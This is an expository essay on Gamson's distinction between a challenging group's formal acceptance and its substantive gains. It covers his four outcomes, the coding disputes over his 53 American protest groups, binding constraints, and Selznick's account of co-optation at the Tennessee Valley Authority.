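# Formal acceptance and substantive gains: how to tell whether a challenging group has been co-opted

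## What Gamson meant by acceptance and new advantages

Co-optation is an outcome of protest in which the people in charge come to accept a group that opposed them, but the people the group speaks for gain nothing new. The American sociologist William Gamson (1934–2021) gave the word this meaning in *The Strategy of Social Protest*, a 1975 study of protest groups that he enlarged in 1990. Scholars of social movements have argued over his definitions ever since. The questions behind them apply to any group that wants to change the conduct of a more powerful body, from nineteenth-century trade unions to the AI safety organizations that now advise or test the companies they hope to restrain.

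Suppose a city's transit authority stops running buses at night, and some riders form an association to get them back. The authority ignores the association for a year, until a new director starts inviting it to the monthly planning meetings. The association's president speaks at every meeting for three years, the minutes record her remarks, and the authority thanks her by name in its annual report. But in those three years the authority makes the same decisions it would have made without her, and it does not bring back the night buses.

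Gamson judged the success of every group he studied on two separate questions: whether its opponent came to accept it as a body that speaks for the people it represents, and whether those people got anything new. The authority came to accept the riders' association, but the riders got nothing new, so the association succeeded only on the first question.

### Challenger, antagonist, constituency, beneficiary

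A challenging group, or challenger, is an organized group that tries to change what a target does but is not among the interests the target routinely consults. Gamson calls the target, which may be a government or a company, the antagonist. The term implies no particular hostility.

A challenger, unlike an ordinary lobby, is outside the circle. In *The Political Consequences of Social Movements*, Amenta, Caren and colleagues (2010) exclude the Chamber of Commerce and the American Medical Association, however politically active, because business owners and doctors do not lack political power. The textbook chapter *Social Movements* credits Gamson with the related idea that movements turn to protest because they lack the access that interest groups typically have. On either account, a challenger can stop being one. If the authority consults the riders' association for long enough, the association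 becomes part of the circle.

A challenger's constituency is the people it tries to mobilize, whose time and money it needs. Its beneficiary is the set of people who would gain if it got what it asks for. These can be nearly the same people, as in a union, or quite different ones. The American antislavery societies of the 1830s, for example, recruited largely among free Northerners on behalf of people enslaved in the South. The riders' association recruits regular passengers, but its beneficiary includes a hospital cleaner who walks home at two in the morning and has never heard of the association.

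That gap affects the scoring because new advantages have to reach the beneficiary. A grant to the association or a salaried post for its president doesn't count, since neither benefits the cleaner.

### Four signs of acceptance

Giugni (1994), in *The outcomes of social movements*, quotes the definition from Gamson's 1990 edition, in which acceptance means that the antagonist comes to regard the challenger as "a valid spokesman for a legitimate set of interests". Praise from newspapers or a large membership may help to bring this about, but neither counts as acceptance, because acceptance has to come from the antagonist. Gamson looked for four signs of it: consultation, negotiation, formal recognition and inclusion.

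Consultation is the weakest sign of acceptance. The antagonist seeks out the challenger's views on a matter that affects the people the challenger speaks for, as when the transit authority sends the association a draft timetable and asks for comments. Attending an open public hearing does not show acceptance, since anyone may attend. An invitation from a sympathetic third party does not show it either. If a friendly city councillor holds a hearing on night buses and calls the association's president as a witness, this is evidence that the councillor takes her seriously, but the authority may still not.

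Negotiation goes further, because the antagonist bargains with the challenger over terms and so treats the challenger's agreement as worth having. The clearest cases are continuing negotiations, in which the two sides expect to meet again. A single late-night conversation to get protesters out of the lobby is poor evidence of acceptance, because a manager would have the same conversation with anyone blocking the door, whatever he thought about whom they represented.

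Formal recognition requires the antagonist to state, usually in writing, that the challenger speaks for a particular constituency. An employer does this when it signs a document naming a union as the bargaining agent for its machinists. Acknowledging that a group exists is not enough, and neither is thanking it in an annual report, as happened with the riders' association.

Inclusion means that the challenger's people hold posts inside the antagonist's organization or the state, and hold them as the challenger's people. If the authority hires the association's best analyst and she resigns her membership to take the job, the association has lost an analyst without gaining inclusion. In the United States, appointment to a bureaucracy or a special commission is a far more common route to inclusion than election. Amenta and colleagues caution that whoever codes such appointments must separate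 people who took part in the challenge from people who merely belong to the population it hoped to help. A night-shift nurse's seat on the authority's board is evidence that the authority accepted the association only if she came from the association.

Groups do not all gain these signs in the same order. A union may have full recognition and a signed contract but no seat on the company's board, and an advisory panel may seat a group's officers without ever bargaining with them. The signs also differ considerably in what they require of the antagonist. An invitation takes up an afternoon, whereas an employer who recognizes a union has usually given up the option of dealing with workers one at a time. Calling both "acceptance" hides that difference, so anyone who claims that a group has won acceptance should specify which sign supports the claim.

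### Judging new advantages

The second half of the definition, again as Giugni quotes it, is that "the group's beneficiary gains new advantages during the challenge and its aftermath". The main difficulties are deciding who judges whether this has happened, how long to wait before judging, and how large the gains must be.

Gamson relied mainly on historians' accounts to judge outcomes. In his essay for Williams, Gamson and Tilly (1981), *Three Perspectives on Three Books*, he said he had tried to use secondary sources wherever possible and primary ones only as a last resort. Coders therefore worked from a historian's account of what the group's beneficiary received and whatever that historian reported about how the group and its antagonist saw the result. These views may differ, since an association's officers have reasons to announce a victory to their members, and an authority may prefer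 to present a concession as something it had planned all along. Suh (2012), in *Intricacies of Social Movement Outcome Research and Beyond*, points out that participants can judge objectively identical outcomes differently and objectively different outcomes the same way. Several of Gamson's critics complained that he had not separated perceived from objective success. A historian writing decades later has less at stake than either party but can use only the records that survived.

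The period extends past the end of the challenge because laws take time to pass, agencies take time to act on them, and a group may dissolve before its proposals come into force. But it has no obvious end point. Most people would count night buses that return eighteen months after the association folds, but not ones that return after twenty years, under a different authority and with driverless vehicles. A longer period includes more of the group's gains and also more changes that would have happened anyway.

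Under Gamson's definition, a beneficiary who receives what the challenger sought while the challenge is going on has gained new advantages, whatever produced them. Showing that the challenger produced them is the separate task of attribution, which can fail even when the timing looks perfect. Suh reports that Soule and colleagues tested the belief that the American women's movement had raised legislators' support for women's issues between 1956 and 1979. They found the link to be spurious because the growing number of women in paid work had both helped the movement and improved women's position. Gamson's scheme would still count such gains as new advantages.

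Amenta and colleagues read Gamson strictly, taking success in new advantages to mean that the group mainly realized its goals. They think this standard works well for a movement with one overriding aim, such as votes for women or a ban on alcohol, but badly for a movement with far-reaching aims, which can fall well short of its program and still win a great deal for the people it speaks for. The quoted phrase could also be read more loosely, so that any real gain counts. Suppose the riders' association asks for nine night routes and gets two. It fails to win new advantages on the strict reading but succeeds on the loose one.

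The word "new" is also hard to apply to a group that aims to prevent something. Suppose the authority plans to cut the morning service as well, but drops the plan after the association objects. The riders have nothing they did not have before, so a literal reading of "new" would exclude this result. That seems wrong when preventing the cut was the whole aim. It is probably better to compare the result with what the authority would otherwise have done, but the coder then needs evidence about a decision that was never carried out, which historians seldom have.

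A share in decision making can look like either acceptance or a new advantage. *The Outcomes of Social Movements*, a textbook chapter, divides what movements win from institutions into substantive gains, such as new laws or one-time benefits, and structural gains, such as a share in decision making. It counts women's suffrage as structural because the vote gave women a part in choosing governments. Yet suffrage was also what the suffrage organizations wanted for their beneficiary. Looking at who received the voice settles most such cases. The vote was a new advantage because it went to women at large, whereas a seat on an advisory committee for the officers of a suffrage society would have been acceptance. The same chapter counts getting a concern onto the opponent's agenda, for instance through government hearings, as a substantive gain. In Gamson's terms, a hearing is at most a sign of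 acceptance, and it becomes an advantage only if something comes of it.

### The four outcomes

Two yes-or-no questions give four possible answers, and Gamson named each of them. Here they are for the riders' association.

| | Riders gain new advantages | Riders gain nothing new |
|---|---|---|
| **Authority accepts the association** | *Full response*: the authority bargains with the association and restores the night buses. | *Co-optation*: the authority invites the association to every meeting, and there are no night buses. |
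| **Authority does not accept the association** | *Preemption*: the authority restores the night buses and goes on refusing to meet the association. | *Collapse*: the authority ignores the association, which gives up, and there are no night buses. |

Full response and collapse are what people ordinarily mean by success and failure. Gamson asks about acceptance and new advantages separately to distinguish the other two outcomes, preemption and co-optation. In preemption, the antagonist gives the beneficiary something but leaves the challenger outside, often with less to complain about and fewer people willing to come to its meetings. In co-optation, the antagonist accepts the challenger but gives the beneficiary no new advantages.

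Suh describes the two mixed cells a little differently. He defines preemption as concessions without a place in decision making, and co-optation as a place in decision making without concessions. This gives the same result in many cases, but it narrows acceptance to participation. Gamson's acceptance is broader, because it includes cases where an antagonist recognizes a group as the voice of its constituency and consults it respectfully, but gives it no part in decisions. If such a group's beneficiary gets nothing, the group is clearly co-opted under Gamson's definition, but not under Suh's, which requires a place in decision making.

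A group's place in the grid also depends on how one judges acceptance and new advantages. The nuclear freeze campaign of the early 1980s failed to halt the arms race, but according to *The Outcomes of Social Movements*, it put arms control on President Reagan's agenda and pushed him to begin negotiations with the Soviet Union. Suppose, hypothetically, that the administration never treated the campaign as a valid spokesman. The campaign would then count as collapse if new advantages require that a group mostly achieve its goal, and as preemption if opening the talks was enough. Gamson's readers have used the four categories more than he did in his own statistics. Giugni observes that those statistics make little use of the typology and mostly treat acceptance and new advantages as two separate outcomes.

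Gamson's definition of co-optation requires unusually little proof. In everyday speech, to say that an authority has co-opted a group is to accuse the authority of setting out to neutralize its critics, the critics of selling out, or, usually, both. Sociologists also use the word for a process in which an organization absorbs outsiders to protect itself, which requires evidence of how and why it absorbed them. Placing a group in Gamson's co-optation cell doesn't require showing that the authority had a particular motive or that the group had a change of heart. The director who invited the riders' association may have sincerely hoped to learn from it, and the president may have demanded all nine routes as firmly at the thirty-sixth meeting as at the first. The association still belongs in the co-optation cell because the authority accepted it and the riders gained nothing new.

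This makes the claim much easier to check. Motives are poorly documented, and a group's opponents and former friends will describe its "softening" in ways that nobody can verify, whereas invitations and bus timetables are on paper. But the cell also includes some groups that few people would call co-opted. One is a group that had a fair hearing and lost the argument, perhaps because night buses really were unaffordable. Another is a group that won acceptance only last month, too recently for any gains to have followed, and it would be more accurate to record that group as "co-opted so far".

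The cell also misses some groups that people would ordinarily call co-opted. Suppose the association's officers grow comfortable in their seats, quietly drop eight of the nine routes from their demands, and get the ninth. This is a full response to their current demands, but it may well be co-optation when judged by their original ones. A coder therefore has to fix the list of demands at some date, preferably before the invitations started. Otherwise a group that lowers its aims can avoid being classified as co-opted.

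### Why acceptance counted as success

Gamson counted acceptance as one form of success. As Goldstone (2004) puts it, a movement could succeed in this sense by moving from outside institutional politics to become a legitimate actor within it, even if it achieved none of its policy goals. Gamson took this view because of the argument his book was meant to settle.

In the decades after the Second World War, many American political scientists were pluralists, Robert Dahl the best known among them. They believed that power was spread among many competing groups rather than held by a single elite. In their view, no group won all the time, and people with a serious grievance could organize, enter the contest and bargain for a share of power. Giugni reads *The Strategy of Social Protest* as basically a critique of this view. The book opens with a chapter on "the permeability of the political arena",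 and a later one is titled "The limits of pluralism". Gamson tested the pluralist view by tracing what became of 53 American challenging groups active between 1800 and 1945.

For that purpose, Gamson had to treat entry, which acceptance measures, as an outcome in its own right. He doubted whether outsiders could get into the political arena, though he had no need to deny the extensive bargaining that pluralists could point to among groups already inside. Counting policy gains alone would not have settled the question, because an antagonist can grant a group benefits without accepting it, as happens in preemption. Each of the three outcomes other than full response poses a different problem for pluralists. Collapse suggests that the arena was closed to the group. Preemption leaves the beneficiary better off for now, but with no recognized spokesman to defend the gain later. Co-optation is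 a problem for anyone who takes a group's acceptance as proof that the system responds to it.

There is also a practical case for valuing acceptance. Amenta and colleagues argue that the greatest impact a challenger can have is to give its group continuing leverage, so that later efforts yield more than earlier ones. Their main example is winning the vote. Acceptance can do this on a smaller scale. A union that gains recognition but loses its first wage claim can make another the next year without having to fight again to get the employer to deal with it. Trade unions made up a large share of Gamson's sample, which may help explain why he valued acceptance.

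The same review gives the strongest reason to discount acceptance. Amenta and colleagues note that democratic states now generally recognize challenging organizations, so scholars of political outcomes seldom study acceptance itself. They find a modified version of inclusion more useful. If almost every group that asks for a meeting gets one, we learn little from meetings about how open the system is. This applies less to companies, which are mostly free to ignore whomever they like. But where acceptance is easy to grant, many groups can end up in the co-optation cell without anyone intending it, and it matters more whether a group won new advantages.

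### Binding constraints

A new advantage can be almost anything the challenger sought and the beneficiary received, such as money or a more respectful official name. Amenta and colleagues distinguish policies that agencies routinely enforce, whose benefits continue until someone acts to stop them, from one-time symbolic benefits designed mainly to reassure voters or other onlookers. For a challenger that wants to limit what a powerful body does, this difference is the main consideration, so the test should be stricter than Gamson's.

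A binding constraint is a requirement that limits what the target would otherwise do, that the target cannot waive alone, and whose breach can be detected and is penalized. If the transit authority responds to the riders with a statement that night service is a priority, the statement limits nothing. A resolution to run buses until two in the morning would limit the authority, but its board could repeal the resolution at the next meeting. If the state instead makes hourly night buses a condition of its annual grant, the authority cannot waive the requirement alone. The condition binds if the state also receives the vehicle logs and withholds money for missing services. Without the logs, a breach may go unnoticed, and without the penalty, the authority can admit the breach and carry on. The size of the penalty also matters, because the authority may simply pay a fine that is smaller than what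 it saves by not running the buses.

American equal employment laws combine the same parts. Amenta and colleagues describe these laws as prohibiting a set of practices, giving people legal remedies, and creating an agency, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. An employer cannot exempt itself from such a law, and a worker who suffers discrimination has somewhere to take the complaint. Congress could repeal the law, but it is still binding because the decision to lift the constraint belongs at least partly to someone other than the target.

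Binding constraints are therefore a small subset of what a challenger might win for its beneficiary. If the authority pays for free taxis home during one hard winter, the hospital cleaner has a new advantage, but the authority is still free to run no buses in the spring. An association that had won those taxis and its seat at the planning meeting could fairly claim a full response on the looser reading of Gamson's scheme, without having constrained the authority. A constraint can also come without acceptance. The state might impose its grant condition after a newspaper reported on the cleaner, while the authority was still refusing to answer the association's letters.

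## The 53 American groups and the disputes over their coding

Modern scholarship on social movements was just emerging when Gamson published his book on the 53 groups, the sociologist Edwin Amenta recalls in the American Sociological Association's *Critical Mass Bulletin* (2024). Scholars still treat the book as a landmark, and the *Critical Mass Bulletin* (2025) announced a two-day conference to mark the book's fiftieth year. But scholars have never agreed on how Gamson coded the groups, which statistics suit so small a sample, or whether anything a group does affects its chances.

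### Drawing and coding the sample

Fuller, in an overview of what makes social movements effective, reports that Gamson chose the 53 groups at random from hundreds that existed in the United States between 1800 and 1945. Random selection mattered because anyone who picks examples from memory will think of the abolitionists, the suffragists and the big industrial unions, which people remember largely because they had some success. A random sample also includes forgotten groups.

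The sample cannot include groups that left no trace. The coders also relied on historians' accounts, and historians probably write less about an association that folded within a year than about one that lasted thirty years. The sample therefore probably overstates how often American challengers succeeded, though nobody can say by how much.

In his essay for Williams and colleagues, Gamson quotes his own admission that, in studying the groups, he had "ripped each from its historical context" and ignored the thousand features that made each challenge unique. This let him compare groups a century apart and look for what the successful ones had in common. He also printed the full dataset at the back of the book, which let other scholars change individual codes and rerun the analysis, as several did.

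Fuller reports that 26 of the 53 groups (49%) won new advantages, meaning that they achieved most or all of what they sought. This strict reading of Gamson's definition enlarges the co-optation cell, because it puts groups that gained only acceptance together with groups that also won a modest part of what they wanted, such as two night routes out of nine. Anyone asking whether acceptance is worth having would want to separate these groups.

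### What the successful groups had in common

Gamson mostly compared two characteristics at a time, such as a group's number of demands and its success. Giugni (1998), in *Was It Worth the Effort?*, lists the main results. Groups did better when they had a single issue rather than many, and when they offered selective incentives (benefits reserved for people who take part, such as strike pay or burial insurance). Successful groups also tended to be bureaucratic and centralized, and to avoid splitting into factions. Whether the times were quiet or turbulent made little difference, although political crises seemed to have some effect.

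The apparent advantage of single-issue groups may come partly from how success was coded. If success means getting most or all of what a group asked for, a group with one demand needs one concession, while a group with five needs three. Suppose an antagonist grants each demand with a probability of 30%, independently of the others. The group with one demand succeeds 30% of the time and the group with five about 16% of the time, even though the latter wins five times as many concessions on average. Having more demands no longer lowers the success rate if the antagonist is more likely than not to grant each one, but few challengers are in that position. Single-issue groups may still have had a real advantage, since an antagonist can settle with them without reopening other issues.

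The finding about factions has a different weakness. Members of a losing group have more to quarrel about, and some will leave because they blame the leaders for the defeat. The higher failure rate among split groups therefore fits equally well with splits causing failure or failure causing splits. To tell these apart, a coder would need to know whether the split came before or after the group's prospects worsened.

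Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward, who studied movements of the American poor, disagreed with Gamson about the value of organization. In Giugni's summary of their 1979 argument, movements have a chance of success to the extent that they avoid building a strong organization. They also held that governments expand welfare to restore order during turmoil and usually withdraw the concessions once it subsides. On that view, a movement that gives up disruption to build a formal organization loses its only leverage over its opponents.

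The two positions may conflict less than they seem to, because organization could affect acceptance and new advantages differently. An antagonist that wants to consult or negotiate with a group needs someone who can speak for it, and a crowd, unlike a body with officers and a membership list, cannot send such a person. Bureaucracy could therefore help a group win acceptance without doing much for its beneficiary, which would put the group in the co-optation cell. Gamson kept the two outcomes separate in his tables, but readers who quote his results usually call both "success".

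### The violence finding and how others used it

Gamson's finding about violence attracted more attention than any of his other results. Fewer than 30% of the groups ever had a violent clash, and Gamson divided these into two types. In the first, hostile outsiders or the authorities attacked the group, which could not or did not fight back, and all of these groups failed. In the second, the group took an active part in the fighting, whoever had started it, and these groups did slightly better than average.

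Gamson refused to conclude from this that violence works, partly because there were few cases. He also thought the pattern suggested that groups turn violent when they are growing stronger and are impatient to reach their goals, rather than out of desperation and weakness, as is commonly believed. If so, a group's confidence can explain both its violence and its success, and a weak group that copied the violence would gain nothing by it. He added that violence was a central strategy for no more than one or two of the groups.

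Little of this survived in the literature. Gamson wrote in 1981 that criticism of the book had bothered him less than others' uncritical simplifications of it, and the same volume contains examples. In it, Williams and colleagues include an abstract of a 1975 article by Alford and Friedland, who took Gamson's research as support for the view that groups using violence achieve the most notable successes. A few pages after Gamson's complaint, John Williams, who compiled the abstracts, wrote that violence is frequently an effective way of achieving goals.

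Studies of strikes give a less favourable picture of violence. Giugni's 1994 review cites Taft and Ross, who examined violent labour conflicts in the United States up to 1968 and concluded that violence almost always harmed the union. Snyder and Kelly found that violent strikes in Italy between 1878 and 1903 succeeded less often than peaceful ones, while Shorter and Tilly found the reverse in France. These results matter for Gamson's because so many of his groups were unions. The findings may conflict partly because studies of strikes count the outcome of each strike, while Gamson followed each group's whole career. A union that lost a violent strike but won recognition from the same employer six years later would count as a failure in a strike study and a success in Gamson's.

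Research on the American city riots of the 1960s did not settle the matter either. In Giugni's summary, Welch found that the riots led cities to spend more on controlling and punishing rioters and much less in their favour. Colby, who compared states, found that riots had a positive influence on redistributive policy. Rioters are not an organized challenger, so these studies test Gamson's claim only loosely, but they show why a coder has to check who received the money.

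### Why so few co-opted groups explain so little

As Giugni observed, Gamson hardly uses the four-way typology in his statistics. The small sample is reason enough, because recoding a few groups can change the results substantially. Suppose that 25 of the 53 groups won acceptance and that five of those 25 gained nothing new. The rate of co-optation among accepted groups is then 20%. If a more sceptical coder read the same histories and decided that three of the other 20 accepted groups had received only promises, those three would move from full response to co-optation, and the rate would rise to 32%.

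| Hypothetical example | First coding | After three groups move |
|---|---|---|
| Full response | 20 | 17 |
| Co-optation | 5 | 8 |
| Groups with new advantages, out of 53 | 26 (49%) | 23 (43%) |
| Co-opted share of the 25 accepted groups | 20% | 32% |

The same three decisions lower the overall success rate by about six percentage points, which would change few conclusions about protest in general, but they enlarge the co-optation cell by 60%. Disagreements over codes therefore matter far more in studies of co-optation than in studies of success.

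Even if every code is right, five co-opted groups out of 25 accepted are too few to estimate the rate of co-optation precisely. If the 25 are a random sample of all American challengers that won acceptance, a standard 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about 9% to about 39%.

Explaining why some accepted groups gain nothing is harder still, because only five groups were co-opted. If four of those five had split into factions, compared with eight of the 20 groups with a full response, the rates would be 80% and 40%. But even if splits had nothing to do with co-optation, chance would put at least four of the 12 split groups among the five co-opted ones about 14% of the time. Most social scientists would not publish a finding on that evidence. If they also wanted to allow for each group's demands, size and use of violence, they would soon have more characteristics to consider than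 co-opted groups.

A historian can still learn a good deal from five groups by studying what happened to each after it gained formal acceptance. But the 53 groups cannot be used to reliably estimate the rate of co-optation or to explain its causes statistically.

### Goldstone's reanalysis and Gamson's reply

Jack Goldstone's March 1980 article in the *American Journal of Sociology* was the most damaging attack on Gamson's conclusions. Goldstone proposed changes to the data and looked at when groups succeeded as well as whether they did. According to Giugni, Goldstone found that a group's organization and tactics had no effect on its success, and that a stochastic model could account for the timing of success without either.

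In the simplest stochastic model, every group has the same probability *p* of success in every year, however it is organized. The share of groups that have succeeded after *t* years is then 1 − (1 − *p*)^*t*. With *p* at 5%, about 40% of groups will have succeeded after ten years and about 64% after twenty. If bureaucratic groups usually last twenty years and loosely organized ones ten, a table of final outcomes will show a much higher success rate for the bureaucratic groups, even though they had no advantage in any given year. If the actual dates of success follow the same curve for both kinds of group, there is no effect of organization on the yearly chance of success to explain.

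Goldstone wanted to replace Gamson's emphasis on organization with one on national crises, meaning disturbances that affect the whole political system. In the example, a crisis might raise every group's yearly chance of success from 5% to 30%, and the groups that succeed are those that happen to be active when it comes. Gamson had also found that crises seemed to matter. They disagreed about whether a group's own choices also made a difference.

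Goldstone's argument has two weak points. First, a group that lasts twenty years gets twice as many chances to succeed as one that lasts ten, and officers, dues and membership lists exist largely to keep a group going. Organization could therefore be valuable even if every group has the same chance of success in a given year. Second, with only about 26 successes spread over 145 years, a test will often miss an effect of moderate size, so failing to find one is weak evidence that it does not exist.

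If Goldstone is right, though, a group in the co-optation cell may have done nothing wrong. It may have won a seat and then gained nothing for a decade because no group was gaining anything in those years. An identical group with the same seat might have won a great deal ten years later.

Gamson answered in the same journal, and the following year he wryly described the exchange, in the third person, in his essay for Williams and colleagues. He said Goldstone had called the book unscientific and faulted it for not using certain techniques of data analysis. His reply was that Goldstone, the technician, had missed the point by losing sight of the broad theoretical argument and the historical cases. This is a fair complaint about a model that assigns every group the same yearly probability, but it does less to show that the original tables were sound.

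Gamson also conceded that he had been defending the less vulnerable side of his work. Historians were best placed to challenge the more vulnerable side, because they knew the individual groups and could have judged whether the coders had got them right, but almost none took part. Gamson counted only one passing reference to the book in the history journals that Williams had searched, though he pointed out that historians publish mainly in books, which the search left out. The argument over the 53 groups was thus largely among sociologists and political scientists. Gamson later included the reanalyses in his 1990 edition, where he wrote that the dispute had shown "contrasting approaches to general issues of sociological theory, methods, and practice".

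### Three more analyses of the same groups

Other scholars reworked the data because two-way tables can make the effect of one characteristic look like the effect of another. In a hypothetical set of 50 groups, 20 want to replace their antagonist and all fail, while the other 30 ask for less and 24 of them succeed. Five of the 25 bureaucratic groups want to replace the antagonist, compared with 15 of the 25 loosely organized ones. If bureaucracy makes no difference among groups with the same kind of goal, bureaucratic groups will still succeed 64% of the time (16 of 25) and loose ones 32% (8 of 25). Multivariate methods estimate the effect of each characteristic while holding the others constant.

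Steedly and Foley (1979) used several such methods in *The success of protest groups* and found that groups threatening to replace or destroy established groups usually failed, and that groups with many strong allies did better than those fighting alone. In Giugni's account of their results, the most important factor was not seeking to displace anyone, followed in order by the number of alliances, the absence of factions, specific and limited goals, and willingness to use sanctions.

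Steedly and Foley's reanalysis also shows how hard it is to tell whether a finding has been confirmed. Giugni's 1998 review counts them among those who supported Gamson on violence, but they report in their abstract that the use of violence does little to improve the prediction of outcomes. The two statements can be reconciled if sanctions include peaceful pressure, such as strikes and boycotts, and had a real but small effect. Even so, a reader who knew only Giugni's summary would overestimate what violence achieves.

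Steedly and Foley say that their models explained most of the variance in how successful the groups were. This is weaker evidence than it sounds in a sample of 53, because each characteristic added to a regression explains some of the differences by luck. Twenty characteristics made of random numbers would on average account for about 38% of the variance (20 divided by 52). An equation that fits these groups well may therefore fit other groups much worse. A single scale of success is also poorly suited to studying co-optation, because it can give the same score to a group that won only acceptance and a group that won only gains.

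In 1981 Mirowsky and Ross asked what determined whether a protest group succeeded. They sorted the possible causes into characteristics of the group, such as its beliefs, goals and organization, the actions of third parties that supported or opposed it, and the wider situation. According to Giugni, they concluded that the group's own characteristics mattered most, above all its beliefs and goals. But Gamson had collected much more information about the groups than about their surroundings, and factors measured in more detail are likely to explain more.

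It is also odd to say that a group controls its goals as it controls its filing system. A group that wants to abolish an institution could improve its chances by asking for a seat on the institution's board instead, but many of its members would call that surrender. If groups do better when they don't threaten anyone's position, some of the successful groups in the data may have reduced their demands in advance.

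In 1992, Frey, Dietz and Kalof prepared three versions of the data: Gamson's original, one with Goldstone's changes, and one with their own. Running the same analysis on several codings is the right way to test how much a disagreement over codes affects the result. They looked only at new advantages and found that groups did better if they avoided both displacement goals and factions. They did not conclude from this that Goldstone was wrong, and called for a model that "incorporates both strategy and structural constraints".

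Of the findings from the 53 groups, those on displacement goals and factionalism have thus held up best. Steedly and Foley found evidence for both, as did Frey and his colleagues. The evidence that violence and bureaucracy matter is weaker. But these analyses were designed to explain success or new advantages, and they do not compare accepted groups that made gains with accepted groups that made none.

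### Problems in the data themselves

Better statistics cannot correct a wrong code or a case that should have been counted differently. The sociologist Morris Zelditch raised several objections to the coding and counting in a 1978 review essay, and a European team led by Keith Webb collected others in 1983. Giugni summarizes both.

Zelditch doubted that the 53 groups were independent. Statistical tests normally assume that each group's result is unrelated to the others', but protest groups watch each other, and so do their opponents. If a railway company recognizes a machinists' union, a boilermakers' union has a better chance of recognition afterward. The two successes are then closer to one piece of evidence than to two. Because only a handful of groups were co-opted, a single wave of recognition without substantive gains in one industry could account for most of them.

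The large number of trade unions makes this more likely and also complicates the study of co-optation. When an employer recognizes a union, the two sides often sign a contract at the same time, and the contract usually contains something the workers wanted. Acceptance and new advantages therefore tend to arrive together, so a sample full of unions will make it look as though groups that gain acceptance generally also get results. That pattern is a poor guide to groups whose opponents can consult them for years without signing anything.

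The critics also questioned what Gamson had counted as a group. Over several decades, an organization may merge with a rival, change its name or lose half its members to a breakaway. Suppose the riders' association splits, the original body fades away, and the breakaway wins back the night buses. A coder who follows the original body would record a divided group that failed, while one who treats both halves as one continuous challenge would record a divided group that succeeded. The finding that factions do harm depends partly on such choices.

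Goldstone and Zelditch were among those who criticized how Gamson measured outcomes. The complaint about perceived versus objective success matters most for groups that have just won a seat. A historian who relies on the officers' letters may repeat their claim of victory, and a coder who accepts it will record a full response. If the historian relies instead on a disappointed member who left, the same group may look co-opted.

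Zelditch was also concerned about attribution, since outside forces affect what a group wins and may combine with its tactics in ways that a table cannot separate. Giugni illustrates the difficulty with a case from 1995, when Shell gave up its plan to dispose of the Brent Spar rig at sea after Greenpeace called for a boycott and drivers, particularly in Germany, stayed away from the company's filling stations. Giugni points out that one cannot simply rule out that someone else, such as a politician, changed the company's mind, even though the boycott seems the obvious cause. There must be much more doubt about what produced the gains of a farmers' league in the 1870s than about the cause of one well-publicized decision that took a few weeks.

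Zelditch also noted that Gamson had not distinguished between mobilization by challengers and mobilization by groups already inside the political system. The 49% success rate is hard to interpret without a comparable rate for insiders. If established lobbies also get most of what they want about half the time, being an outsider is very little disadvantage, but if they get it nine times out of ten, the disadvantage is large. The pluralists and their critics were arguing about the size of this disadvantage.

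Webb's team reported that critics found the design static. The coding records whether a group was accepted and whether it gained new advantages, but not which came first. One union may win recognition and use it over ten years to raise wages, while another wins a wage rise through a strike and is recognized only afterwards, when the employer has nothing left to protect. Both count as full responses, but recognition could have produced the gain only in the first case. Without the dates, even many full responses would not show that acceptance helps.

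The team tried to do better by following interactions between protest groups and their opponents over time and in more than one country. Morris and Herring (1984), in *Theory and Research in Social Movements*, report that the work covered 180 protest groups in six nations between 1960 and 1980. If co-opted groups were as common there as in the example above (five in 53), the sample would contain about 17 of them. That is enough for a cautious comparison, provided the coders agreed on which groups were co-opted.

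## Co-optation as a process in the Tennessee Valley Authority and community mediation

Philip Selznick's *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949) is the best-known account of co-optation as a process rather than an outcome. It describes how the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency, absorbed the established farm interests of its region and ended up defending their program against other reformers.

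Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) in 1933 to control floods, improve navigation, generate electricity and make fertilizer in a poor region that covers parts of seven southern states. Its directors had good reason to worry about its survival. Private power companies fought it in the courts for much of the 1930s, and its power to force families off their land to make way for reservoirs made it unpopular with them. The directors adopted what they called a grass-roots approach, working through institutions that already existed in the valley. Selznick, who did his research at the agency in the early 1940s, wanted to find out what this approach did for the agency itself.

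### Selznick's formal and informal co-optation

Selznick defines co-optation as the process by which an organization absorbs new elements into its leadership or policy making "as a means of averting threats to its stability or existence" (quoted in Betz, 1964, *Philip Selznick*). The definition doesn't specify what the newcomers gain, so unlike Gamson's, it covers both groups that gain a great deal and groups that gain nothing.

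Selznick divided co-optation into two kinds. In formal co-optation, an organization openly gives outsiders posts, contracts or a part in running a program because it needs to look legitimate or needs help reaching many people. The outsiders share the work and the public responsibility, but the organization's existing leaders still make the decisions.

TVA's fertilizer program relied on this kind of co-optation. The agency made phosphate fertilizer and wanted farmers to test it on their own land, so it encouraged them to form county associations, which helped choose the test farms and distribute the fertilizer. The members had meetings and committees, but they did not decide what TVA produced or what its farm policy was. By mid-1949 cooperative associations served all but 10 of the valley's 125 counties, and their main activity was still buying and handling fertilizer.

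In informal co-optation, the outsiders already have enough power to threaten the organization, and its leaders let them influence decisions in return for support. Leaders seldom announce this arrangement, because a public agency that admitted to it would seem to be working for a private interest. The reference entry *co-optation* lists elite status, specialist knowledge, and the potential ability to threaten essential commitments or goals as the grounds on which organizations choose outsiders, and those chosen on the last ground are unlikely to settle for a title alone.

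The two kinds are easy to confuse because a powerful group may also hold a formal post. The best evidence is what happened when the outsiders disagreed with the organization's other advisers. The outsiders probably had only the appearance of authority if their objections never changed a decision, but if policy repeatedly shifted toward their position, they had some real authority, even if their official role was modest.

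### How farm interests changed the agency

TVA's three directors divided the work among themselves in 1933. Harcourt Morgan, a former president of the University of Tennessee, took charge of agriculture, and David Lilienthal, a lawyer, took charge of electric power. The chairman, Arthur Morgan (no relation), an engineer, concentrated on the dams and on broader plans for the region.

Harcourt Morgan decided to run the farm program through the land-grant colleges, the public universities that Congress had endowed with federal land to teach subjects such as farming. Each college's extension service placed an agent in almost every county to advise farmers. TVA paid for extra staff, and the colleges supervised them. TVA was new and had no farm advisers of its own, so this was a sensible way to reach thousands of farms quickly.

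But the colleges were allied with the American Farm Bureau Federation, a private lobby in which larger and wealthier farmers had the most influence. County agents had helped to organize it, and in many counties the agent and the local farm bureau still worked closely together. When TVA took in the colleges, it also tied its farm program to the Farm Bureau. Most officials in TVA's own agricultural department came from the colleges, and Selznick found that they acted as the colleges' representatives inside the agency in disputes with other departments.

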